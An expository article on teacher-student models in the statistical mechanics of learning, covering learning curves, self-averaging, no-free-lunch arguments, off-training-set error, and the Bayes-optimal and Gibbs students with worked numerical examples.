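# Teacher-Student Models in the Statistical Mechanics of Learning: Prediction Error Averaged over Random Teachers and Data

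## The setting: a random teacher, a student and a set of examples

In a teacher-student model of learning, the theorist picks a rule, the teacher, at random from a known distribution and uses it to label random inputs. A learning procedure, the student, receives these labelled examples and must predict the labels of new inputs. Because the theorist knows every probability involved, the student's average error is well defined and can often be computed. Physicists developed the model in the late 1980s to study neural networks, using methods they had built for disordered magnets. It is still in regular use, and Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) call it a "canonical theoretical test bed" in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*. In knowledge distillation, "teacher" has a different meaning: a large network whose outputs train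 a smaller one.

In supervised learning, a procedure receives a training set D of m pairs, each an input x with its label y, and must predict the label of an input outside D. The input might be the pixels of a photograph and the label "cat" or "dog". A loss function assigns a number to each prediction. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is an error rate. The squared loss (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the predicted label, suits labels that are real numbers. A lookup table would have a low loss on the training set but be useless on new inputs, so learning is judged by the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. The learning curve is this expected loss as a function of m, and it also shows how many examples a given error rate requires.

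An older theory of learning, based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, gives upper bounds on this curve that hold for any source of data. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way.) Practitioners often complained that the bounds were far too pessimistic. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, traced the pessimism to the theory's assumptions that the rule is the hardest in its class, the inputs follow the hardest distribution, and the student picks the worst rule that still fits the data. A teacher-student model replaces each of these worst cases with a probability distribution.

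### Three random draws

The theorist first draws the teacher. In most models N numbers, the weights, specify it completely; write them as a vector w. The distribution they come from, P(w), is the prior on teachers. Next the theorist draws m inputs independently from a distribution P(x). Each input then gets a label from P(y | x, w), which is the teacher's rule plus, in some models, noise. The probability of a whole run is the product

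P(w, D) = P(w) · ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ) P(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),  with i running from 1 to m.

For yes-or-no labels, the usual noise flips each label with probability ε. If ε = 0, one disagreement with the data rules out a candidate, and the candidates that agree with all m examples form the version space. If ε is above 0, a disagreement counts against a candidate but doesn't rule it out. Each point on the learning curve is the loss on a new pair from the same source, averaged jointly over the teacher, the training set and the new pair.

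The student has access to D but not to w, and the theorist chooses what else it is given. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, separate the case in which the student has the full and correct prior and noise model from the case in which it has only part of this information, or none. The student is matched in the first case and mismatched in the second. Saying that a student "knows" the prior means only that the true P(w) appears in its formula. A matched student can in principle make the best possible predictions. Whether the student could reproduce the teacher's rule given unlimited data is a separate question. The teacher is realizable if some student in the class computes exactly that rule.

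Statisticians have long argued over where a prior should come from. In this setting the prior is P(w), because the theorist draws the teacher from that distribution. Zdeborová and Krzakala acknowledge that real data aren't guaranteed to come from a known prior. They adopt the Bayesian set-up because it has the clearest link to physics, and they don't claim that it is the more correct school of statistics.

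### Posterior, entropy and information

Bayes' theorem turns the joint probability into the posterior, the distribution over teachers given the data:

P(w | D) = P(w) · ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) / Z.

The input probabilities cancel because they do not depend on w. Z is the sum (or integral) of the numerator over all w. Statisticians call Z the evidence, and physicists call it the partition function. The free energy is minus the logarithm of Z.

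A tiny case fixes the remaining quantities. Suppose the teacher is a cut point at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each with probability ¼, and that inputs above the cut have label 1. The first example is x = 0.5 with label 1. Here is what a matched student can compute, without noise and with one label in ten wrong:

| Quantity | Definition | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior on the four cuts | probability of each teacher given the data | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 |
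| Entropy of the posterior | −Σ p log₂ p, the remaining uncertainty | 1 bit | 1.47 bits |
| Mutual information between teacher and label | average fall in the teacher's entropy once the label is known | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of posterior q from prior p | Σ q log₂(q/p) | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

Before the example, the entropy was 2 bits. The information a label gives depends on the input. At x = 0.3, only the lowest cut would produce a 1, and the noiseless label would give 0.81 bits on average. Haussler and colleagues show that a yes-or-no label never gives more than one bit on average, whatever the class of rules.

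The divergence also measures how far a student's assumptions are from the truth. If the four cuts are equally likely but the student assigns them ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the divergence of the true prior from the assumed one is 0.25 bits. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats; one bit is 0.693 nats.

### Three examples

The threshold teacher is the continuous version of the case above. Its single parameter is a cut point t, drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Inputs are also drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and the label is 1 when x is above t and 0 otherwise. If the inputs 0.15, 0.42, 0.71 and 0.90 have labels 0, 0, 1 and 1, then t lies between 0.42 and 0.71. That interval is the version space, and the posterior is uniform over it. A student that places its cut at s errs exactly when a new input lands between s and t, so its error rate is |s − t|. This model can be solved with school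 calculus, so it is a good check on more advanced methods.

The linear teacher has N weights and produces y = w·x + noise. Each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/N, so the variances sum to 1. The N components of an input are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The part of the label that depends on the input has a variance of about 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/σ². Squared loss is the natural choice. Zdeborová and Krzakala illustrate the case N = 1 with a school physics exercise in which the teacher is a value of the acceleration of gravity, the examples are noisy heights of a falling body at known times, and the student has to recover the acceleration. The problem is different when N is large and the number of measurements is comparable to it. Krogh and Hertz studied that regime early on in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear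 Perceptrons*. Their linear student learned to imitate a teacher from αN examples with binary inputs, and they tested how well it agreed with the teacher on all 2ᴺ possible inputs.

The perceptron, the simplest neural network, outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, y = sign(w·x). The inputs are again N independent Gaussian numbers. Two priors on the teacher's weights w are standard. In the spherical perceptron, w is uniform on the sphere of radius √N. In the binary perceptron, each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so there are 2ᴺ possible teachers. The student is a perceptron of the same kind with weights v.

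How good is such a student? The answer depends on one number, the overlap R = w·v/N, which is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. (For vectors of other lengths, divide w·v by the product of the lengths.) Teacher and student each cut the input space in half with a plane through the origin, and they disagree on the inputs that fall in the wedge between the planes. Gaussian inputs favour no direction, so the wedge's share of the probability is the angle divided by π. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, use this argument to get

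error rate = arccos(R)/π.

At R = 0 the student is guessing, so its error rate is ½. The error rate is ⅓ at R = 0.5 and about 14% at R = 0.9. It is still 4.5% at R = 0.99, because near R = 1 the error shrinks only as the square root of 1 − R.

The two priors also give version spaces of different shapes. Each noiseless example rules out half of the sphere, and the remaining region is convex and therefore connected. Binary students are corners of a cube, and moving between two that fit the data by flipping one weight at a time may require passing through others that don't. This is more of a problem for algorithms that search the version space than for calculating averages over it.

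### Why physicists took it up

In a simple model of a magnet, N atomic magnets called spins each point up or down, and the energy depends on how neighbouring spins line up. In a spin glass the interactions between spins are random, with some favouring parallel neighbours and others opposite ones. These interactions were set when the alloy cooled and stay fixed while the spins fluctuate. Physicists call this fixed randomness quenched disorder.

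Learning in a binary perceptron has the same form. The student's N weights are the spins, the number of training mistakes is the energy, and the random examples are the frozen disorder, since they stay fixed while the weights change. Mézard's *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) describes the network's couplings as the variables in thermal motion and the patterns as the quenched parameters. In earlier work on neural networks, such as John Hopfield's model of memory, the neurons fluctuate and the weights are fixed. Elizabeth Gardner's calculations in the late 1980s let the weights vary, which made learning a problem in statistical mechanics.

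If each label is wrong independently with probability ε, a candidate that disagrees with k of the m labels has likelihood εᵏ(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. This is proportional to exp(−βk) with β = ln[(1 − ε)/ε], which is exactly the Boltzmann factor for a state with energy k at temperature 1/β. An error rate of one label in ten gives β ≈ 2.2, and noiseless labels correspond to temperature zero.

Physicists mainly expected to gain predictability. The share of heads typically strays from one half by 16 percentage points in 10 coin tosses, and by half a point in 10,000. Many properties of large disordered systems likewise vary less as the system grows. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues rely on this when they replace ln Z per weight with its average, because its variance over teachers and data sets vanishes as the system grows. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging, and in a large system its average describes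 nearly every individual case.

They take the thermodynamic limit, in which N and m both go to infinity while the load α = m/N stays fixed. With N = 1,000 and α = 3, the student has 3,000 examples. Classical statistics instead keeps N fixed and lets m grow, which eventually makes almost any sensible method look good. The ratio is fixed because the number of examples needed tends to grow with N. In the binary perceptron, for example, the teacher carries N bits and each label provides at most one, so fewer than N examples can never identify the teacher. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby found more broadly that the number of examples should generally grow in proportion to N for the error to fall by an amount that stays finite at large N. The threshold teacher has only one parameter, so it has no thermodynamic limit.

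### Where the setting came from

Gardner began by studying how many random input-label pairs a perceptron can store. Random labels follow no rule, so the perceptron has nothing to generalise. In 1989 Gardner and Bernard Derrida published "Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks", which includes a "model B" where a perceptron supplies the labels. Zdeborová and Krzakala date the teacher-student setting to that paper. Krzakala's lecture slides (2019) also list Carnevali and Patarnello (1987) and Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989) as origins.

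Others took up the idea at once. In *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989), Györgyi and Tishby trained a perceptron on noisy examples of a rule defined by a "reference perceptron", and presented this as a departure from earlier studies of random rules. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found that students with discrete weights can jump abruptly from poor to perfect generalisation. Their 1992 paper covered both realizable and unrealizable rules, and a survey of the field appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 1993. In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* (2002), a review of the field's textbook by Andreas Engel and Chris Van den Broeck, Hertz wrote that the physicists' unique contribution was to calculate average properties in the thermodynamic limit. Other researchers had mostly analysed worst cases, often for finite networks.

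Later work has extended the setting in several ways. In *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026), the teacher network generates the whole data set, including the inputs, and the student trains on it. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues keep Gaussian inputs and noisy labels but give the teacher a hidden layer, with random weights in both layers.

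## What the average is taken over, and what it can hide

Besides the teacher, the training set and the test point, the average behind a learning curve covers any random choices that the student makes. Written from the outside in, with E for an average over whatever stands in the subscript, the expected loss after m examples is

G(m) = E_w E_{D|w} E_u E_{(x,y)|w} L(ŷ(x; D, u), y).

The symbol u stands for the student's own randomness, such as a network's starting weights or a Gibbs student's draw of a rule from the posterior. A deterministic student has no u. The innermost average runs over a fresh input x and its label y. If noise flips each label with probability ε, even a student that has learned the teacher's rule exactly will disagree with a fraction ε of the labels. A student that differs from the noiseless rule on a fraction g of inputs has an error rate of ε + (1 − 2ε)g on noisy labels,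 which is 14% for g = 5% and ε = 10%. As a result, g can fall to zero while the error rate on noisy labels levels off at ε.

Leaving out one or both of the outer averages gives other quantities, and they are easy to confuse. The threshold teacher, with its single cut point t, is simple enough to compute them all. Suppose the student places its cut halfway between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, using 0 or 1 as the endpoint when there is no such input. With four examples:

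| Quantity | What it averages over | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| G(w, D) | test point only; t = 0.5 and inputs 0.15, 0.42, 0.71, 0.90 | 6.5% |
| G(w) | test point and training set; t = 0.5 | 9.4% |
| G | test point, training set and teacher | 8.3% |
| Largest G(w) over all teachers | test point and training set; t = 0 or t = 1 | 10% |

All but the top row come from one formula. For a teacher with cut t, averaging over m uniform inputs gives

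G(t) = [1 − tᵐ⁺¹ − (1 − t)ᵐ⁺¹ + |1 − 2t|ᵐ⁺¹] / (2(m + 1)),

and integrating over t gives 1/(2(m + 2)).

The error in a single run can exceed even the 10%. If t is close to 0 and all four inputs are near 1, the student puts its cut near 0.5 and gets almost half of new inputs wrong. Worst-case theory, including the VC bounds, deals with this by allowing a small probability of an unlucky training set.

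### Self-averaging

Someone who trains a model usually does it on one data set, so the error they get is G(w, D). The averaged curve is a good guide only if G(w, D) stays close to it, which it doesn't for the threshold teacher. When m is large and t is not at the edge, the gaps between t and the nearest input on each side are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1/m. The student's error is half the difference between the gaps, which is also exponentially distributed, so its mean and standard deviation both shrink as m grows but remain equal to each other.

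Large models behave differently because their error depends on a sum over many weights. The overlap R of two unrelated binary perceptrons is the average of N random signs, so it fluctuates less as N grows, like the share of heads in coin tosses. With N = 10,000, the rate at which the two disagree typically differs from one half by only a third of a percentage point. The argument is harder for a trained student because training makes its weights depend on one another, but physicists rely on the same conclusion. They treat the error as self-averaging, meaning that at a fixed load nearly every data set gives the same error once N is large.

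*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, proves an error bound for finite classes of rules, noiseless labels, and a teacher that belongs to the class. The proof adds up, over all students with an error above some level, the probability that each one fits all m examples. Above a critical level, this sum shrinks to zero in the thermodynamic limit. With probability approaching 1, every student in the version space, the set of students that fit the data, therefore has an error below that level, and data sets that leave a worse student become vanishingly rare. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that all data sets lead to the same error.

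Self-averaging also describes the limit of infinite N, and real systems have finite N. Binary students can jump abruptly to perfect generalisation as the number of examples grows, and near that jump the same number of examples may be enough in some runs and not in others. If half of the runs end with an error of 20% and half with none, the average is 10%, although no run has that error.

### When the choice of teacher matters

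For the perceptron, the average over teachers changes nothing. Any teacher on the sphere can be rotated into any other, and rotating Gaussian inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so a student that favours no direction has the same learning curve for every teacher. The binary perceptron has a smaller but sufficient symmetry, since flipping the signs of a weight and the matching input component turns one teacher into another. Haussler and colleagues fix an arbitrary binary teacher and count the students that differ from it in j weights. There are "N choose j" of them, each with error rate arccos(1 − 2j/N)/π, whichever teacher is chosen. In these cases, averaging over teachers only makes the calculation easier, and the worst teacher has the same learning curve as the typical one.

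The symmetry has to hold for the student too. A student that ignores its data and always uses the same weight vector has error 0 for one teacher and error 1 for the opposite teacher, and its average error is ½.

Monotone conjunctions have no such symmetry. Each input is a string of N random bits, and each rule picks some of the bits and outputs 1 only if all of them are 1. The rule that picks no bits always outputs 1. Haussler and colleagues add a rule that always outputs 0, and they work out the learning curves with each of these two rules as the teacher.

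If the teacher is always true, every label is 1, and each example eliminates every rule that uses a bit that is 0 in that example. This removes about half of the remaining bits each time, so roughly log₂N examples are enough to eliminate all the wrong rules, or about 10 when N is 1,000 and 20 when N is a million. For large N the error drops suddenly. With c·log₂N examples, the worst rule that still fits the data has an error approaching 1 if c is below 1 and 0 if c is above 1.

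Learning is slow when the teacher always outputs false. A rule that uses ten bits is then wrong only when all ten are 1, which happens once in 1,024 inputs, so a thousand examples may well include no such input. Haussler and colleagues bound the error g of the worst rule that still fits the examples by solving −ln(2g) = −c·ln(1 − g). The bound is about 13% at c = 10 and still about 3% at c = 100.

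Suppose the theorist draws the teacher uniformly from the 2ᴺ subsets of bits. Each bit is then in the rule with probability ½, and the label of a random input is 1 with probability (3/4)ᴺ, which is 0.3% for N = 20. A student that has seen no data and always answers 0 therefore has an average error of only 0.3%, and the averaged curve starts almost at zero and stays there. This student starts with an error of 100% on the always-true teacher, but that teacher has a probability of about one in a million, so it has no visible effect on the average.

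### Test points inside and outside the training set

All of these errors allow the test input to repeat a training input. The ordinary error, which the literature calls IID error (for "independent and identically distributed"), draws the test input from the same P(x) as the training inputs. The off-training-set error draws it from P(x) restricted to inputs that are not in D. Grossman, Knill and Wolpert (1995), in *Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers*, object that ordinary error rewards a student for memorising its examples. They add that in some applications, such as predicting protein structure for drug design, only unseen cases matter.

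In most teacher-student models, it makes no practical difference whether the prediction error counts inputs already seen in training. With Gaussian inputs, the chance of a repeat is zero, so the two errors are equal. With inputs of N random bits they can differ, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, cite a bound of m/2ᴺ on the expected difference for m training examples when all inputs are equally likely. For a million examples of 40 bits each, that is less than one in a million. They add that the two errors are often very close for uneven input distributions too. The distinction matters when there are few possible inputs or when some recur often. It also affects what can be proved without assumptions about the teacher, which is why it is central to the no-free-lunch theorems.

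### Averaging over every possible teacher

David Wolpert, who proved the best-known of these theorems, uses what he calls the extended Bayesian formalism. It treats the teacher's rule f and the student's rule h as separate random variables, with a joint distribution over f, h, the data D and the resulting loss. The student sees only the data, so P(h | f, D) = P(h | D). Conventional Bayesian analysis has no separate P(h | D), because it assumes that the student uses the true posterior. Treating f and h separately allows for any student, including one whose prior is wrong.

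For a given training set, the expected off-training-set loss is then

E(c | D) = Σ_h Σ_f P(h | D) · C(f, h, D) · P(f | D),

where C is the loss on unseen inputs when the teacher is f and the student has chosen h. This is the average form of the inner-product formula in Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. One factor, P(h | D), describes the student and has nothing to do with the world. Another, P(f | D), describes the world and has nothing to do with the student. How well the student generalises depends on how well they are aligned, as measured through C. Wolpert had made a related point in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*: no purely a priori argument can show that fitting the training set goes with low error outside it, so anyone who trains a network this way relies on an assumption about the physical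 universe.

The no-free-lunch theorem covers the special case in which P(f) is uniform over all functions from inputs to labels. Seeing some labels then leaves every labelling of the other inputs equally likely. Any h the student picks is therefore wrong on each unseen yes-or-no label with probability ½, so every student has the same expected off-training-set error, whatever the training set.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with someone who tries to predict, on three successive mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of outcomes and 128 ways of basing each prediction on the mornings before. Whatever the method, each morning's guess is right for exactly one of the two outcomes, so every pattern of right and wrong guesses belongs to exactly one sequence. The method makes no errors in one sequence, is wrong one time in three in three sequences,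 wrong two times in three in another three, and always wrong in one. If the eight sequences are equally likely, the expected error is

(1·0 + 3·⅓ + 3·⅔ + 1·1)/8 = ½.

The argument extends to more labels. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions that map the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to the same set. A student learns that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit, exactly one in 19 has any given value at 0, so a student with a uniform prior has learned nothing about f(0). Choosing a prior based on past problems doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as one data point in a larger learning problem, where the same count applies.

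The result depends on the loss function. Wolpert (1995) notes that quadratic loss, unlike zero-one loss, distinguishes between algorithms without any assumption about the teacher. For example, if unseen labels are 0 or 1 with equal probability, a student that always predicts ½ has an expected squared loss of ¼, while one that predicts 0 or 1 has an expected squared loss of ½. The first student does better by hedging, without using the data.

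### Are all algorithms equal?

Wolpert's best-known illustration is about cross-validation, which chooses among candidate algorithms by testing each on data held back from training. Anti-cross-validation chooses the candidate that did worst. The two have the same expected off-training-set error when averaged uniformly over targets. Wolpert concludes that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on as many targets as the reverse, if each target is weighted by the size of the win. He also concludes that preferring cross-validation requires an assumption about which targets occur. In the 2020 paper he calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving results about non-uniform ones, and he doesn't claim that real-world targets follow it. The 1995 paper also allows that cross-validation may do better in the worst case, even under zero-one loss, so two algorithms with the same average error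 over teachers need not have the same maximum error.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to reading the theorem as "all algorithms are equivalent". They argue that giving every function the same probability amounts to assuming that the labels already seen carry no information about the rest, so there is nothing to learn and all students perform equally well on average. Wolpert had argued that the uniform case isn't special, because the tie reappears when one averages over all possible priors. They reply that this average is also uniform, one level higher, and raises the same question. In their view, anyone who claims equivalence has to justify the uniform average, and Wolpert has not done so.

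They keep a weaker statement that needs no average. For every student that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another student does well. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) calls such results absolute, and calls results that depend on a probability distribution over situations measure-relative.

Learning theory proves guarantees that hold for any source of data, which can seem to conflict with the tie between students under the uniform average. Suppose a student picks the rule with the fewest training errors from a finite class F. Its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most √(ln|F|/(2m)), where m is the number of training examples. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, that is 1.9 percentage points. A student that picks the rule with the most training errors ends up equally close to the worst rule in F. Wolpert argued in 2020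 that such guarantees hold the teacher fixed and count all inputs, and that converting them into statements about unseen inputs takes an assumption about P(f), however large the input space. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the guarantees hold under every prior, including the uniform one, and that the error on all inputs and the error on unseen inputs are often practically equal. They explain the tie by noting that under the uniform prior the best and worst rules in F both have an error close to ½, so the two students converge on different rules that are both useless. This seems to settle the matter, because it shows how the guarantees and the tie can both hold without relying on the difference between the two kinds of error.

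A teacher-student model assumes a prior that is far from uniform. With ten-bit inputs there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, and binary perceptrons make up at most 1,024 of them. Drawing the teacher from these few makes the examples informative. The best student in the class has error 0 and the worst has error 1. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that some such bias must come from outside the data, and argue for a preference for short programs that can use the information already at hand. Wolpert had commented that an earlier proposal of this type assumes a particular prior, which is consistent with the theorem.

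### When more data raises the error

Grossman, Knill and Wolpert consider a matched student, a case the uniform average leaves out. More examples lower this student's ordinary error or leave it unchanged, but they can raise its off-training-set error, even when the student is Bayes-optimal.

Three inputs are enough to show how. Let input a always have the label 1, and let fair coin flips decide the labels of b and c. The student knows all this. Now suppose that a turns up 90% of the time and b and c 5% each. Here is the expected error before and after one example, with the case of equally frequent inputs for comparison:

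| Inputs | Error | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 90%, b and c 5% each | ordinary | 5% | 4.75% |
| a 90%, b and c 5% each | off-training-set | 5% | 45% |
| one third each | ordinary | 33% | 22% |
| one third each | off-training-set | 33% | 33% |

The error rises from 5% to 45% because the first example is usually a, which removes the easy and common input from the test and leaves only the coin flips. The student hasn't become any worse at predicting, and a student that always answers 1, whatever the data, shows the same rise. Grossman and colleagues note more generally that the off-training-set error of a student that never learns can vary with the size of the training set when sampling is uneven.

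They use an idea called refinement to explain when the rise is impossible. The joint distribution of the training set, the test input and its label for m + 1 examples is a refinement of the distribution for m examples if some rule for mapping the larger situations to the smaller ones, such as deleting the last example, reproduces the smaller distribution exactly. A student with m + 1 examples could then apply this rule and face the same problem as before, with the same expected loss. The Bayes-optimal student has the lowest expected loss of all students with m + 1 examples, so its error can't rise.

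The condition always holds for ordinary error, because the test input is independent of the examples. It holds for off-training-set error if all inputs are equally likely, because after the last example is deleted, every input outside the shorter training set has the same chance of being the test point. If some inputs are more common, they are also more likely to be in the deleted example, which rules them out as test points. They are then the test point less often than they would be if the shorter training set were all the student had seen. In the three-input case, a is the test input with probability 90% before any example and only 9.5% after one, so deleting the example doesn't restore the original problem. The result holds for the Bayes-optimal student with any noise and any loss function. Grossman and colleagues also prove it for the Gibbs student, under a condition on the loss that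 zero-one and quadratic loss both meet.

The guarantee is for the average over teachers, and the error can rise for a particular teacher even when all inputs are equally likely. Take two inputs whose labels are both 1 with probability 50%, both 0 with probability 30%, and different with probability 20%, split evenly between the two ways of differing. With no data, the best student answers 1 for both inputs and has an average error of 40%. After seeing one label, it predicts the same label for the other input, and its average off-training-set error falls to 20%. But if the teacher gives the two inputs different labels, the error rises from 50% to 100%. Grossman and colleagues show that, with equally likely inputs, the error can rise for one teacher only if the error averaged over all teachers falls.

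## The Bayes-optimal student and the Gibbs student

A student that has the true prior and noise model can work out the best possible prediction one test input at a time. The proof only changes the order of the random draws. In the definition of the average, the theorist draws the teacher w, then the training set D, then a test input x and its label y. Drawing D and x first, and then y from

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | D) dw,

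gives every combination of D, x and y the same probability as before. This is the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the label probabilities of all candidate teachers, weighted by the posterior. In the new order, the expected loss of any student is

G(m) = E_{D,x} Σ_y P(y | x, D) · L(ŷ(x; D), y).

The student's prediction ŷ can depend on both D and x, so for each pair we can choose the ŷ that minimizes the sum over y. No other student has a smaller sum for any pair, so none has a smaller average. Choosing at random among several predictions doesn't help, because the expected loss is then an average of their losses, which can't be below the smallest of them.

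The argument does not depend on the loss function or the kind of teacher. Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, study a teacher with a hidden layer and treat the Bayes-optimal error as a lower bound on the error of every learning procedure, Bayesian or not. Reaching this bound can take a lot of computation. For a binary perceptron, for example, the integral over w is a sum over as many as 2ᴺ rules.

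### How the loss decides the prediction

Under log loss, the student assigns probability q(y) to each label, and its loss is −ln q(y) nats when the true label is y. If p is the posterior predictive distribution, the expected loss is the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q. Only the divergence depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so the student minimizes its expected loss by predicting with p.

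Under squared loss, the expected loss of a prediction ŷ is the variance of y under p plus the squared distance between ŷ and the mean of p. The best prediction is therefore the posterior mean.

Under zero-one loss, the expected loss of predicting ŷ is 1 − P(ŷ | x, D), so the best prediction is the most probable label. With binary labels, this is a majority vote among the candidate teachers, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Label noise below ½ makes the vote less reliable but doesn't change which label wins.

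The example with four possible cuts shows how the best prediction depends on the loss. With one label in ten wrong, the posterior on the cuts 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 was 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 after one example. At a new input x = 0.3, only the lowest cut gives a 1, so the label is 1 with probability 0.45 · 0.9 + 0.55 · 0.1 = 0.46. The best student gives label 1 a probability of 0.46 under log loss, predicts 0.46 under squared loss, and predicts 0 under zero-one loss.

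No threshold rule outputs 0.46, so the best student here is outside the teacher's class. Haussler and colleagues call this a philosophical drawback of the Bayes-optimal student, and possibly a practical one. The best student can be outside the class even when it must output a label. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to be any of three two-input perceptrons whose weight vectors are 120° apart. As x goes round a circle, the majority vote of the three changes every 60°, so no perceptron can match it. The vote agrees with two of the three teachers everywhere, so its error rate is 1/3. The best single perceptron has an error rate of 4/9.

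This peculiarity disappears when the perceptron has many inputs. For a typical x, the values of w·x across the posterior spread symmetrically around their mean, so the majority vote is the sign of ⟨w⟩·x, where ⟨w⟩ is the posterior mean of the weights, and a single perceptron with weights ⟨w⟩ gives the same output. *Optimal learning in multilayer neural networks* (Winther, Lautrup and Zhang, 1997) compares the vote with the best single student for a committee machine, a network that outputs the majority vote of several hidden perceptrons. When the number of hidden units is large, the posterior vote and the best committee machine do equally well up to about 7.7 examples per weight. Beyond that point the posterior vote does better, but its advantage shrinks as the number of examples grows.

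### The most probable rule

A student could also pick the single rule with the highest posterior probability, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) rule. This gives it the best chance of identifying the teacher exactly, but Haussler and colleagues warn that it may predict quite poorly. Suppose one rule has posterior probability 0.4 and three others, near-copies of one another, have 0.2 each. If the lone rule disagrees with the other three on half of all inputs, its error rate is about 30%, while the vote sides with the three and errs about 20% of the time.

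The same thing happens when the goal is to recover the teacher's weights. Suppose a binary teacher has three weights and the posterior is split equally between (+, +, −), (+, −, +) and (−, +, +). Choosing the more probable sign for each weight gives (+, +, +), which can't be the teacher but always has two of the three weights right. Each candidate has only 5/9 of the weights right on average.

Zdeborová and Krzakala point out that the difference hardly matters when the number of examples m far exceeds the number of parameters N, because the posterior is so narrow that its peak and mean nearly coincide. They expect the MAP rule to overfit badly in general when m and N are comparable. The linear teacher with Gaussian weights is an exception, because its posterior is Gaussian and so has its peak at its mean.

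### The Gibbs student and the Nishimori identity

The Gibbs student draws one rule from the class at random, according to the posterior, and uses it for all its predictions. If the labels are noiseless, it draws the rule from the version space with probability proportional to the prior. Haussler and colleagues studied the Gibbs student as an average-case alternative to analyzing the worst rule that fits the data. Physicists studied it because they often model training as a process that lowers the number of mistakes while random disturbances perturb the weights. After a long time, the weights follow the Boltzmann distribution, which is the posterior when the temperature corresponds to the true noise.

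To calculate the Gibbs student's error, one needs the joint behaviour of its rule and the teacher. Let w* be the teacher, and let w, w₁ and w₂ be independent draws from the posterior given the same data. For any function f of two rules,

E f(w*, w) = E f(w₁, w₂),

where E averages over teachers, data and draws. Physicists call this the Nishimori identity or Nishimori condition, after Hidetoshi Nishimori's work on spin glasses.

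The proof again changes the order of sampling. Since P(w*) P(D | w*) = P(D) P(w* | D), we can draw D first and then draw the teacher from the posterior. Given D, w* and w are then independent samples from the posterior, so (w*, w) has the same distribution as (w₁, w₂), and f has the same average over both. The function f may also depend on D and on a test input. If the student has the wrong prior or noise model, its samples and the teacher come from different distributions, and the equality typically fails.

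Choosing the overlap as f shows that, on average, two posterior samples overlap with each other exactly as much as one of them overlaps with the teacher. Without access to the teacher, a matched student can therefore estimate how close it is to the teacher by drawing two samples and computing their overlap. Similarly, its expected error under its own posterior equals, on average, its actual error.

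Ghio, Aragon and colleagues (2023), in *Bayes-optimal inference for spreading processes on random networks*, use this to test an algorithm that reconstructs an epidemic on a network from partial observations, for instance to find patient zero. They compare the algorithm's estimate of its own accuracy with its actual accuracy against the true epidemic. The two agree closely over large ranges of the parameters. They disagree in some small regions where the algorithm also has trouble converging, which Ghio and colleagues attribute to the finite size of the networks. The test can expose an algorithm that isn't optimal, but passing it doesn't show that an algorithm is optimal, because a student that ignores the data and reports the prior probabilities would also pass.

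### How much worse is the Gibbs student?

Under squared loss, noise adds the same σ² to every student's expected loss, so students differ only in their excess loss, the expected loss minus that of a predictor that knows the teacher. Let f_w(x) be the output of rule w before noise. For fixed D and x, let V be the variance of f_w(x) over the posterior. The Bayes-optimal student predicts the posterior mean. The teacher's output is a draw from the same posterior, so its expected squared distance from that mean is V. The Gibbs student's output is a second, independent draw, and the expected squared difference between two independent draws is 2V. Averaged over D and x, the Gibbs student's excess loss is therefore exactly twice the Bayes-optimal student's, for any teacher model, prior and number of examples. The Bayes-optimal student's excess loss is called the minimum excess risk.

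For zero-one loss the factor varies. Let p be the posterior probability that the teacher's noiseless label at x is 1. The vote disagrees with the teacher with probability min(p, 1 − p). The Gibbs student disagrees when its label is 1 and the teacher's is 0, or the reverse, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is at most min(p, 1 − p), Haussler and colleagues conclude that the Gibbs student's error is at most twice the optimum.

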